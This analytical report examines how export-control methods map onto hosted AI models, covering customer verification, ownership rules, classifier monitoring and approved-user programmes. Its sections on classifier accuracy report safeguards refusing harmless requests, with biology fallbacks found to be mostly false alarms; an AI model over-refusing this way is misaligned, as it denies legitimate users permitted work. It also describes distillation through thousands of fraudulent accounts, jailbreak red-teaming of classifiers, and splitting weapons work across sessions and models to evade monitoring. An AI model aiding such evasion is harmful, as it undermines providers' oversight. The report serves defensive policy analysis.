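A passport is weak evidence of whether the deemed export rule applies to someone, since a Chinese engineer with a US green card is exempt but could still show a Chinese passport. Most providers have never collected this information, and in June 2026 Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality when a government order required it.

### The 2024 proposal for cloud customers

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring US companies that rent out computing infrastructure to identify their customers. It was mainly worried about foreign hackers, who rent US servers briefly and move on before investigators can trace them, but it also wanted to know when foreign customers trained powerful AI models.

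Each provider would write a customer identification programme, under which it would collect every applicant's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, means and source of payment, and the network addresses used to reach or manage the account. BIS left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome.

The provider would then have to verify only its foreign customers and their foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner was anyone who exercised substantial control over the customer or held at least 25% of it. The provider could use documents or other evidence, as long as it reached a reasonable belief about the person's true identity. It would need a policy for refusing, monitoring or closing accounts it could not verify, and a way for legitimate customers to challenge mistakes. It would have to keep the records for two years after the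 account closed or the customer last used it.

One weakness was that an applicant who passed as American would avoid verification. BIS recognised this and asked whether the data it had chosen would let providers tell foreign customers from domestic ones.

US resellers would have the same duties as the original provider. Foreign resellers would need their own programmes, and the US provider would have to give BIS a copy of a reseller's programme within ten days of a request. If the provider received evidence that a foreign reseller was not running such a programme, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Once a year, each provider would certify that it had updated its own programme and report how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer.

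Providers would also report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. BIS planned to define such models by technical conditions, which might include the computing power used in training. The report would include the customer's identifying details and notice of the training run.

The proposal does not appear to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The duties to report training runs and to make foreign resellers verify their customers came from Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The duty to identify direct customers came from an earlier order that the revocation left in place, so BIS could still revive that part.

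BIS estimated the cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate assumes 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, most of which BIS thought the rule would not affect. BIS also said it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits. It hoped to limit the burden by letting each provider design its own checks and by exempting companies with strong programmes against abuse. It refused to exempt small companies because an attacker could use even a small provider. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), a trade association, says in its response, *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), that most of its members are small or medium-sized, so the refusal would have affected much of its membership.

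BIS had already heard other objections in 21 comments on a 2021 notice. Some companies worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy laws. BIS replied that those laws either did not protect the information it wanted or allowed exceptions for collecting it, and proposed limiting access to staff who needed the records. Others, objecting mainly to a related power to restrict accounts from particular countries or people, warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. BIS promised to consider the competitive harm before using the power.

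Some commenters doubted that identification would work, because capable attackers would find ways around it. BIS proposed annual updates to keep up with new threats, but these do not fully answer the objection. Verification can make false accounts harder to create and give investigators records to follow, even if it stops few determined attackers.

### Unlisted companies with listed owners

BIS traditionally applied the Entity List only to the companies named on it. An exporter could sell to an unlisted subsidiary without the licence required for sales to its listed parent, although the connection was a red flag. In September 2025 BIS largely closed this gap with its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties together hold at least 50%, directly or indirectly. The rule covered the Entity List, a separate list of military end users and some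 parties under Treasury sanctions. An exporter that knew a listed party held a stake in a customer but could not determine its size would have to find out, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

Suppose a Singapore software company wants to buy a copy of a US developer's model weights. A listed chip designer owns 30% of the company, a listed maker of surveillance equipment owns 25%, and the founders own the rest. The company itself is not listed, but its two listed owners together hold 55%, so the developer would need a licence if either owner's listing required one for the weights.

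The equipment maker might instead hold its stake indirectly, by owning 60% of a holding company that owns the 25% of the customer. BIS modelled its rule on the Treasury's, under which the holding company is itself restricted because a listed party owns at least half of it. Its whole 25% therefore counts, and the total for the listed parties is again 55%. Multiplying the two percentages would understate the equipment maker's stake as 15% and the total as 45%. If the equipment maker owned only 40% of the holding company, none of the 25% would count.

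A registration certificate would show none of this. The 2024 proposal might not have revealed it either, because BIS defined beneficial owners as individuals, and perhaps no individual behind the two listed companies holds at least 25% of the customer.

The affiliates rule was in force for about six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it in November 2025 for a year, and it was due to return on 9 November 2026. Days before that date, the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce. The rule is not in force in December 2026, but a company that stopped collecting ownership data might have to start again within weeks. Like the Entity List itself, the rule would matter more to companies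 that ship chips or weights than to providers of hosted models.

### Developers' own restrictions

In September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations from using its services if their ownership subjects them to control from places where it does not offer its products, such as China (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). These include any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places. Anthropic said that Chinese companies had been using its services through foreign subsidiaries, and that Chinese law could force them to share data or help the intelligence services.

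Unlike the affiliates rule, which depends on whether the owner is on a list, Anthropic's test depends on where the owner has its headquarters. A Singapore company wholly owned by an unlisted Beijing firm cannot use Claude under Anthropic's policy, but the affiliates rule would not cover it. If a listed local firm owns a company in a supported country, the affiliates rule would apply to that company, but Anthropic's test would not exclude it. The November 2026 rule on rented chips resembles Anthropic's test. Morrison Foerster explain that it covers customers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in an arms-embargoed country or Macau.

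OpenAI relies more on location and identity. It publishes a list of supported countries, and its *API Organization Verification* describes further checks it may require before giving access to certain products and models. A business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration or tax number, official documents and intended use. OpenAI may compare these with public records and screen the business for compliance risks. An individual may have to show a physical identity document and take a selfie. The guidance does not specify an ownership threshold.

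OpenAI also limits how many accounts one person can verify. When it introduced the process in April 2025, an identity document could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Individuals can now verify only one account or organisation. One telephone number, however, can verify up to three accounts, according to OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number*.

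OpenAI and Anthropic apply their strongest checks selectively. An applicant who fails OpenAI's verification keeps its existing access. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said in June 2026 that a new privacy policy allowing requests for identity documents would affect only a small set of flagged accounts. Anthropic now also asks for documents during routine checks and when some users want certain capabilities.

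Anthropic's ownership rule is the stricter policy as written, but the company did not explain in its announcement how it would find out who owns a customer. It can ask a large business for a shareholder chart before signing a contract, but an individual who signs up with a personal email address may never mention an employer.

### False accounts and distillation

The distillation campaigns of the past two years are the best public evidence of how these restrictions fail. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and the model's answer. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

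That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach, so many of the accounts may have looked ordinary individually. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns partly by comparing accounts. Those in the DeepSeek campaign, for example, shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. A provider can therefore learn much more from a card number by checking whether other accounts use it.

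The laboratories generally bought access from commercial proxy services that resell it in bulk. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

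Anthropic has an interest in this dispute because it competes with these laboratories and supports tighter export controls. But it can count the accounts on its own servers, and others have made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of industrial-scale distillation. The US agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described a grey market of intermediaries and premium subscriptions that whole teams of developers shared. Even a genuine identity document would identify only one user of a shared account.

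The advisory's timeline conflicts with the release dates of the models it names. The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. The general accusation is better supported than the timeline.

US officials had already raised the issue with Chinese officials at a meeting in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. They have a point about the technique, which is not illegal and which American developers use on their own models. Their reply does not address the false accounts, which break the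 developers' terms whatever the customer does with the answers.

Distillation also does not need millions of exchanges. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples. A single account could supply that many answers. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that military researchers had trained systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Detection methods that look for large networks of accounts would probably miss a project this small, even if its user posed a greater security risk than a commercial laboratory.

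### Customers' customers

A trading company that buys pumps can usually name the factory that will use them, but a software company that builds a product on a model's API may have a million users, who change daily and have no contract with the model's developer.

Developers mostly deal with this by contract. OpenAI warns that it may block a customer that accesses its API, or offers access to it, outside the supported countries, so the customer has to check where its own users are. A developer can also prohibit resale, require customers to screen their users and reserve the right to inspect their records. OpenAI lets API customers attach a scrambled identifier to each user's requests, so it can tell users apart without learning their names. This helps OpenAI act against one abusive user without closing the customer's whole account, but the identifier does not reveal that person's nationality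 or employer.

BIS's 2024 proposal would have made cloud resellers identify their customers, but hosted models probably fell outside it. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose, and a person who only sends questions to a hosted model is not running their own choice of software.

The checks a developer should require its customers to carry out depend on how much access to the model those customers pass on. A dental clinic that uses a model to book appointments gives patients a narrow service and has no good reason to ask for their passports. A reseller that offers unrestricted access to the same model sells almost the same thing as the developer. If it checks buyers less carefully than the developer would, anyone the developer refuses can go to the reseller instead.

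## Checking what customers do with a hosted model

Before the six pumps shipped, the compliance officer had a signed statement that a dye works would use them to move acids. If the statement was false, the manufacturer's best chance of finding out was a later visit. BIS officers, and occasionally exporters, inspect a small share of shipments abroad to check whether the goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. A pump bolted to the floor will probably still be there three months later, so even a late visit can reveal something.

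A hosted model has no single moment of delivery, and a customer's use of it can change from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a user in China who was building software to plan electronic warfare. Partway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and Patriot missile batteries. A statement of intended use collected when the account opened would not have shown this change.

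Timing also matters legally, because a catch-all control depends on what the exporter knows at the time of export. The pump manufacturer has to consider this once per shipment, but a provider that serves the same customer every day has to consider it repeatedly. What the provider's staff learn one day affects whether it may serve the customer the next. The provider can stop serving the customer at that point, whereas the manufacturer can only refuse to send spare parts once the pump has shipped.

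### From the usage policy to a closed account

The nearest equivalent of an end-use statement is the usage policy that a customer accepts when opening an account. Anthropic's policy, for example, prohibits designing and developing weapons. An end-use statement sets out what a named buyer will do with a particular product. A customer who accepts a usage policy only agrees to avoid prohibited uses and reveals nothing about their purpose. The policy is mainly useful because it gives the provider grounds to close the account later.

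Providers do most of this checking with classifiers, which are models trained to sort text, in this case into exchanges to allow and exchanges to block. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe first scores every exchange while the model is still answering. The probe is a calculation on the model's internal activity and needs very little computing power. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the request and the answer together, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block. In a month-long trial, about 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage.

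Anthropic estimates that its newer classifiers add about 1% to the computation needed to run a model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described the first version, which added 23.7%. A large provider can therefore check every exchange, whereas an exporter of goods such as pumps could not check every use of them.

OpenAI uses a similar design. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model checks the answers against a list of threats and blocks high-risk ones. In some higher-risk uses, the system pauses an answer midway while it runs a further check.

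Some misuse is visible only across a whole account. Anthropic found an app studio that had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. These personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Reviewers find cases like this by looking at volume, timing and the subjects that recur over weeks. OpenAI may send an account that exceeds certain risk thresholds to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a person.

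Human investigators then have to establish what the user was doing. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, they also try to identify who is behind the activity, where the evidence allows, before banning the accounts involved.

A provider can also respond with something milder than a ban, such as a warning after a minor breach or a restriction on what the account can do. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with a more cautious setting, in which the model refuses a wider range of requests, and applies it to accounts it considers higher-risk. Anthropic's Fable models pass some biology questions to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Both companies relax some of these limits for researchers they have vetted.

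### How often the classifiers are right

A classifier can fail by missing a dangerous request or by refusing a harmless one. Developers publish figures on both for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, but the figures measure different things.

The 2025 paper found that Anthropic's first classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues report that the new system flagged 0.05% of queries in December 2025, when it ran in the background on live traffic. That figure includes correct flags, so false flags made up at most 0.05% of queries.

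The improvement in false refusals is probably smaller than the difference between these two figures. One figure is based on conversations and the other on queries, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live queries. The new system's clearer gains were in cost and resistance to attack.

To test that resistance, Anthropic had people spend about 1,736 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. In roughly 198,000 attempts, they found one method that worked on more than five of the questions and none that worked on all eight. The rate of such discoveries was nearly four times as high for the older design. The results indicate how hard the system is to break, but not what share of malicious requests it would catch in ordinary use.

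A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring a detection rate. In roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack sessions, the model gave a harmful answer that a probe used alone failed to flag. The researchers had set the probe to refuse 0.1% of the chats in a public collection. They warn that their method may understate the attackers' success.

OpenAI's system card has figures for biology from its own tests and from SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation:

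| Test | Harmful requests handled safely or refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra without its monitors, tested by OpenAI | 99.8% of severe requests; 97.0% of dual-use requests | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, tested by SecureBio | 82.9% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, with safeguards, tested by SecureBio | 66.2% | 1% |

SecureBio's score for Astra is lower than OpenAI's, even though SecureBio tested the model with more safeguards switched on. The two organisations most likely differed on which requests they considered dangerous. When SecureBio tested the earlier model, it noted that the answers it counted as failures varied in how risky they were. In SecureBio's tests, Astra's stricter system refused 17 percentage points more of the harmful requests than its predecessor, but also nearly five times as many of the harmless ones.

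These refusal rates are much higher than Anthropic's 0.05% partly because the test sets consist of difficult biology questions, which are rare in ordinary traffic. A hospital or a university department would get far more refusals than the average customer.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 supports the same conclusion. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. If the update let through little that was dangerous, most of the original fallbacks were false alarms. Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon.

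None of these figures tells a compliance officer what share of malicious accounts the safeguards find, or what share of innocent accounts they flag.

### A base-rate example

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 10 of which are malicious, and its software flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the others. The software would flag 9 malicious accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about 1 in 112 alerts would be correct.

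The general formula is:

share of alerts that are true = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of accounts that are malicious, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. When b is tiny, f matters far more than d. Perfect detection would give only 10 true alerts in 1,010, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would give 9 in about 109, or 1 in 12.

At half an hour per alert, the original 1,009 alerts would take about 505 hours, or a month's work for three people. Half an hour may be enough to dismiss an alert about a student's homework, but not to trace a front company. If each alert took two days, the provider would need about 100 people to finish in a month. A provider with 100 million accounts and the same rates would need a hundred times as many people.

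This is why providers put a second automated check before the human one. Suppose that check also catches 90% of malicious accounts, wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, and makes its mistakes independently of the first. About 8 malicious accounts and 10 innocent ones would remain, and two people could review them all within a month, at two days per account. But the provider would now miss two malicious accounts out of ten. Real results would also be worse because the mistakes are not independent. For example, a virologist whose legitimate work sets off the first check will probably set off the second.

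Anthropic's 0.05% is a rate per query, so it cannot simply replace the false alarm rate in this example. If queries were refused at that rate at random, an innocent customer who sent 1,000 would have a 39% chance of at least one refusal. A provider that treated every refusal as an alert about the account would soon be investigating many of its busiest customers. Providers have to weigh how serious the flagged requests were and whether they recur.

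An alert with a 1 in 112 chance of being right is still a reason to look, as is a red flag in the goods trade, which also often has an innocent explanation. But an exporter puts a suspicious order on hold while it asks questions, and that response is harder to copy. A provider that suspended every flagged account would shut out about 1,000 innocent customers to stop nine malicious ones. Unless the request was grave, it makes more sense to block only the answer to that request and leave the account open during the review. The account holder may also be a victim. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

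### What developers found in 2026

Anthropic's September report includes five cases of biological research and six involving conventional weapons or the procurement and intelligence work that supports them. OpenAI published shorter reports during the year. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) is about fraud run from Cambodia, and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably originated in China.

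| Case | What the users did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Sought help with a grant application for work on making the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | A classifier blocked the request |
| Bird flu | Planned experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals | Anthropic does not explain |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Drafted a full grant application in about an hour | Anthropic does not explain, but the logins led to a network it had already banned |
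| Venoms and toxins (two cases) | Catalogued or redesigned toxins in state-supported programmes | Anthropic does not explain; it banned the accounts for use from unsupported regions |
| Rocket guidance, torpedo defence, a drone swarm and electronic warfare (four cases) | Wrote weapons software or specifications | Internal investigations into suspected weapons development |
| Russian defence procurement and Chinese intelligence gathering (two cases) | Sourced dual-use goods; studied directed-energy weapons and their suppliers | Anthropic detected the activity but does not explain how |
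| Scams run from Cambodia | Ran investment, romance, gambling and impersonation schemes | A lead from WhatsApp |
| Influence campaigns (two cases) | Wrote posts against US data centres and tariffs | OpenAI does not explain |

Only one of the five biology cases clearly began with a classifier. In that case, the classifier stopped every exchange connected with the chikungunya application, but human investigators had to find out that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions. Anthropic also describes using both automated safeguards and human investigations against hacking, which together led it to ban 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026.

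The reports cannot show how much misuse the companies missed. They also describe cases the companies chose as notable, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse.

The Russian procurement case is the most useful one for an export control officer. A buyer at a Moscow design bureau tried to get German-made magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, through a distributor in China. The buyer said the customer would use them for civilian biomedical work, but had also used Claude to write briefings for a director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic could read those briefings, while an exporter would normally see only the cover story. Even so, Anthropic says such cases are particularly hard to identify, because each request for a quote or a supplier's name looks mundane.

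Even with full access to conversations, a provider may not be able to tell what the work is for. Anthropic describes the biologists as working scientists and does not assert that any of them intended harm. The toxin research could lead to painkillers or poisons, and the classifier let most of it through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic eventually banned those users because of where they were. It could apply its location rule without determining the purpose of their work, much as a licensing officer may refuse an export because of its destination when the buyer's purpose is uncertain.

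Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts. Although the group was chosen for suspicion, most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science.

### What the provider knows after an alert

The EAR definition of knowledge refers to a person's awareness and does not mention software. Even so, a company would have a weak argument if it claimed to know nothing because no employee had read a classifier's alert. Exporters already use software to compare customers with restricted-party lists, and one that shipped goods while a match went unread would struggle to plead ignorance. A provider chooses to install its classifiers, sets their thresholds and decides who reads the results, so leaving the alerts unread could look like conscious disregard of known facts.

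However, an alert alone rarely gives the provider knowledge of misuse. The definition requires awareness of a "high probability", and a 1 in 112 chance is far from that. After the second check in the hypothetical example, the odds are nearly even. Once an investigator has read the conversations and recognised a weapons programme, the provider clearly knows. The most sensible reading is that an alert is a red flag, so the provider must inquire within a reasonable time but need not yet stop.

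The threshold may be lower under section 744.6, where a provider need only know that a service may help a weapons programme. A provider with good evidence that a customer works for such a programme may need a licence even if the customer only wants help with editing.

If software automatically blocks an answer before the customer receives it, the provider has not supplied that help, regardless of what anyone knew. But the attempt is still evidence about the account and is relevant to the customer's next request.

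More monitoring raises a provider's legal exposure in one respect, because the provider must resolve each alert as a red flag, and a backlog of unresolved alerts is a record of what it failed to examine. An exporter that sees no red flag has no general duty to verify, so the rules do not clearly require a provider to build a monitoring system. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to monitor less.

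A provider should not usually switch off a classifier to avoid awkward alerts, because that would be self-blinding. BIS's penalty guidelines also give credit for an effective compliance programme, and ignorance would not excuse an unlicensed export of listed technology. The main danger is generating more alerts than the staff can read. A provider should set its alert thresholds with its review capacity in mind and write down its reasons. BIS could help by stating how long a provider has to review an alert before it counts as knowing what the conversation contains.

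The chikungunya case is harder because Anthropic knew that the researchers were still using its models, but not which requests were theirs. It banned the accounts in May 2026, but the platform's operator was back within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through business partners whose contracts kept their conversations from being stored. Export rules mostly depend on what a company knows about a particular transaction, and they give little guidance on such general knowledge. The partners' accounts at least raise a red flag, and Anthropic could reasonably ask those partners who their customers are.

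### Where the provider cannot watch

All this monitoring requires access to conversations that customers may consider private. People ask models about illnesses, debts and disputes with employers. In the hypothetical example, a stranger would read some of the messages of about 1,000 innocent customers. A classifier that scores an exchange and stores nothing is much less intrusive, but without stored conversations nobody can review an account's pattern of use over several weeks or check whether an alert was right.

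Some business customers negotiate this arrangement, usually for good reasons such as medical confidentiality. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that safe access to dual-use science requires some retained data and evidence of who the user is and where they work. It has acted on this conclusion for its strongest public models. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers must accept 30 days' data retention to use Fable.

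Ordinary encryption protects a request on its way to the server, but the server has to decrypt it to run the model, so a classifier there can read it. Checking is harder when the customer controls the machine, or when the model runs inside hardware that keeps even its operator from seeing the data. The developer can build a classifier into such a system and let it block answers, but the developer's investigators cannot read what the classifier blocked. When a cloud platform hosts the model, the developer depends on the platform to review the logs.

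A customer can also divide a project so that no one sees the whole project. In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, spreading the work over many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why it had failed. Anthropic then banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline and could still use it.

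Closing an account does even less if another company's model will do the same work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages. The chikungunya platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and the Chinese electronic warfare developer ran a second model on an internal network. In such cases, each provider has only part of the evidence, which may not be enough to recognise a weapons project.

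Exporters of goods face the same problem when a buyer orders one part from each of several firms, but the licensing authority can at least compare the applications it receives. AI developers have no equivalent central file of requests or alerts. They share leads with one another and with governments case by case, as WhatsApp did with the Cambodian scam.

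## Approving selected users for restricted capabilities

Safeguards that block dangerous requests also block some people with good reasons for making them, such as virologists and security testers. Export law has long handled this problem by letting particular recipients obtain items that others cannot, and AI developers began to do the same on a large scale in 2026.

### Licences, certificates and validated end users

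A licence lets a named exporter send stated items to named parties for a stated use. US licences generally last four years and often carry conditions, such as a ban on resale. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice. If it intends to refuse an application, it normally gives the applicant its reasons and 20 days to reply.

An end-user certificate is a signed promise from the buyer, or sometimes from the buyer's government, about who will use an item and for what. It usually includes a promise that the buyer will not pass the item on without permission. Licensing authorities ask for the certificate as evidence, and it typically covers one contract. Withdrawing it achieves little once the goods have arrived, though the buyer can lose its remaining licences and be refused future ones if the certificate was false.

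Validated end-user status, under section 748.15 of the EAR, lets exporters send approved items to approved sites of a foreign company without a separate licence for each order. BIS created the status in 2007 for companies in China, later extended it to India, and in 2024 added a version for data centres. Applicants must show a record of civilian work, explain how they will control the items and agree to on-site inspections. A committee drawn mainly from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy must approve the status unanimously but can revoke it by majority vote.

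A company can lose the status without misusing anything. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw it from the Chinese plants of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix at the end of the year, because the arrangement put US companies at a disadvantage. BIS planned to license equipment for running the existing plants, but not for expanding or upgrading them.

### Mythos Preview, Fable and Mythos

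In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a short list of defenders and makers of critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The first recipients included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). By early June the group had grown to roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

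On 9 June Anthropic replaced this all-or-nothing arrangement with two versions of one model. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which fell back to a weaker model for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and suspected distillation. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners could switch to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. Similarly, a validated end user may receive only the items listed in its approval.

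Both models went offline within days because of the government order to Anthropic, but later returned. Anthropic has kept the division in its newer models. Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, is open to approved organisations through a cyber programme, a life sciences programme or a security product for large customers, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Anthropic's cyber tiers

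The cyber programme is the most detailed public example of how a developer approves users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers in October, because its generally available models block most cyber work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants, sets out the conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
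|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Proof of a security programme or professional standing, plus staff background checks | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks the tier below does not allow |
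| Who decides | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |

Some safeguards still apply after approval. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier, and classifiers still block some permitted work by mistake. Anthropic normally requires data retention, as it does for Fable. But an organisation already exempt from retention for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption for internal work, so Anthropic has the least evidence about some of the customers it trusts most.

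Anthropic also restricts what approved users pass on, much as an end-user certificate restricts resale. A security firm needs separate approval before it uses the model for clients. If its staff do the work, the clients may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic avoids the worst form of the reseller problem by not yet accepting applications for products that let outside customers prompt the model freely.

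Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, which is quicker than most government appeals. BIS normally gives reasons for a refusal, but Anthropic does not commit to doing so in its guide.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI has taken a similar approach in cybersecurity. In April 2026 it announced GPT-5.5-Cyber for what its chief executive, Sam Altman, called ["critical cyber defenders"] (Çelebi, 2026). OpenAI vets researchers and organisations, and approved users get a model with fewer guardrails for finding bugs, studying malware and reverse engineering attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

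OpenAI's biology programme is for organisations. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks applicants for proof of their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved users can use OpenAI's mainline models for legitimate work such as vaccine development and genomics. There is a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI offers for frontier life sciences research.

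The contract resembles an end-use statement more closely than an ordinary usage policy does. The customer may do only the work described in its approved application and must tell OpenAI of any material change. The customer also warrants that it has ways to report misconduct, controls against abuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI decides which customers get access, can ask for more documents at any time, and can suspend access without a refund.

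### Managed access to biological tools

Some of the models that worry biosecurity specialists are biological design tools rather than chatbots. These tools learn from DNA or protein sequences and propose new ones. University groups build many of the tools and post the weights online, so nobody vets the users.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, discussed managed access in a 2024 report on safeguards for these tools. Under this approach, low-risk tools would stay open, but researchers would have to show an institutional affiliation and a legitimate purpose to use high-risk ones. The developer or a shared review body would decide whether to grant access. If the tool stayed on a server, its operator could also keep logs and close accounts.

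The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) already run a comparable system for human genetic data. A senior researcher applies, an official of their institution signs the application, and a committee checks the proposed research against the conditions attached to the data. The researcher has to renew the approval every year. A five-person laboratory that has just published a protein model doesn't have the staff that the NIH have for this work, so managed access would probably need a shared service that vets users for many small developers.

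Developers can instead leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data of its genome model Evo 2, then released the weights openly. No one had to vet users, but the model is less useful to virologists with legitimate projects.

### When the government screened the users

In June 2026 the US government helped choose who could use an entire model. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the administration's request. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported for NPR, in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*, that OpenAI had agreed to let the administration screen users.

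Accounts differ on how much control this gave the government. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that officials had approved each of the roughly 20 partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) likewise described a release restricted to customers the administration had approved. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

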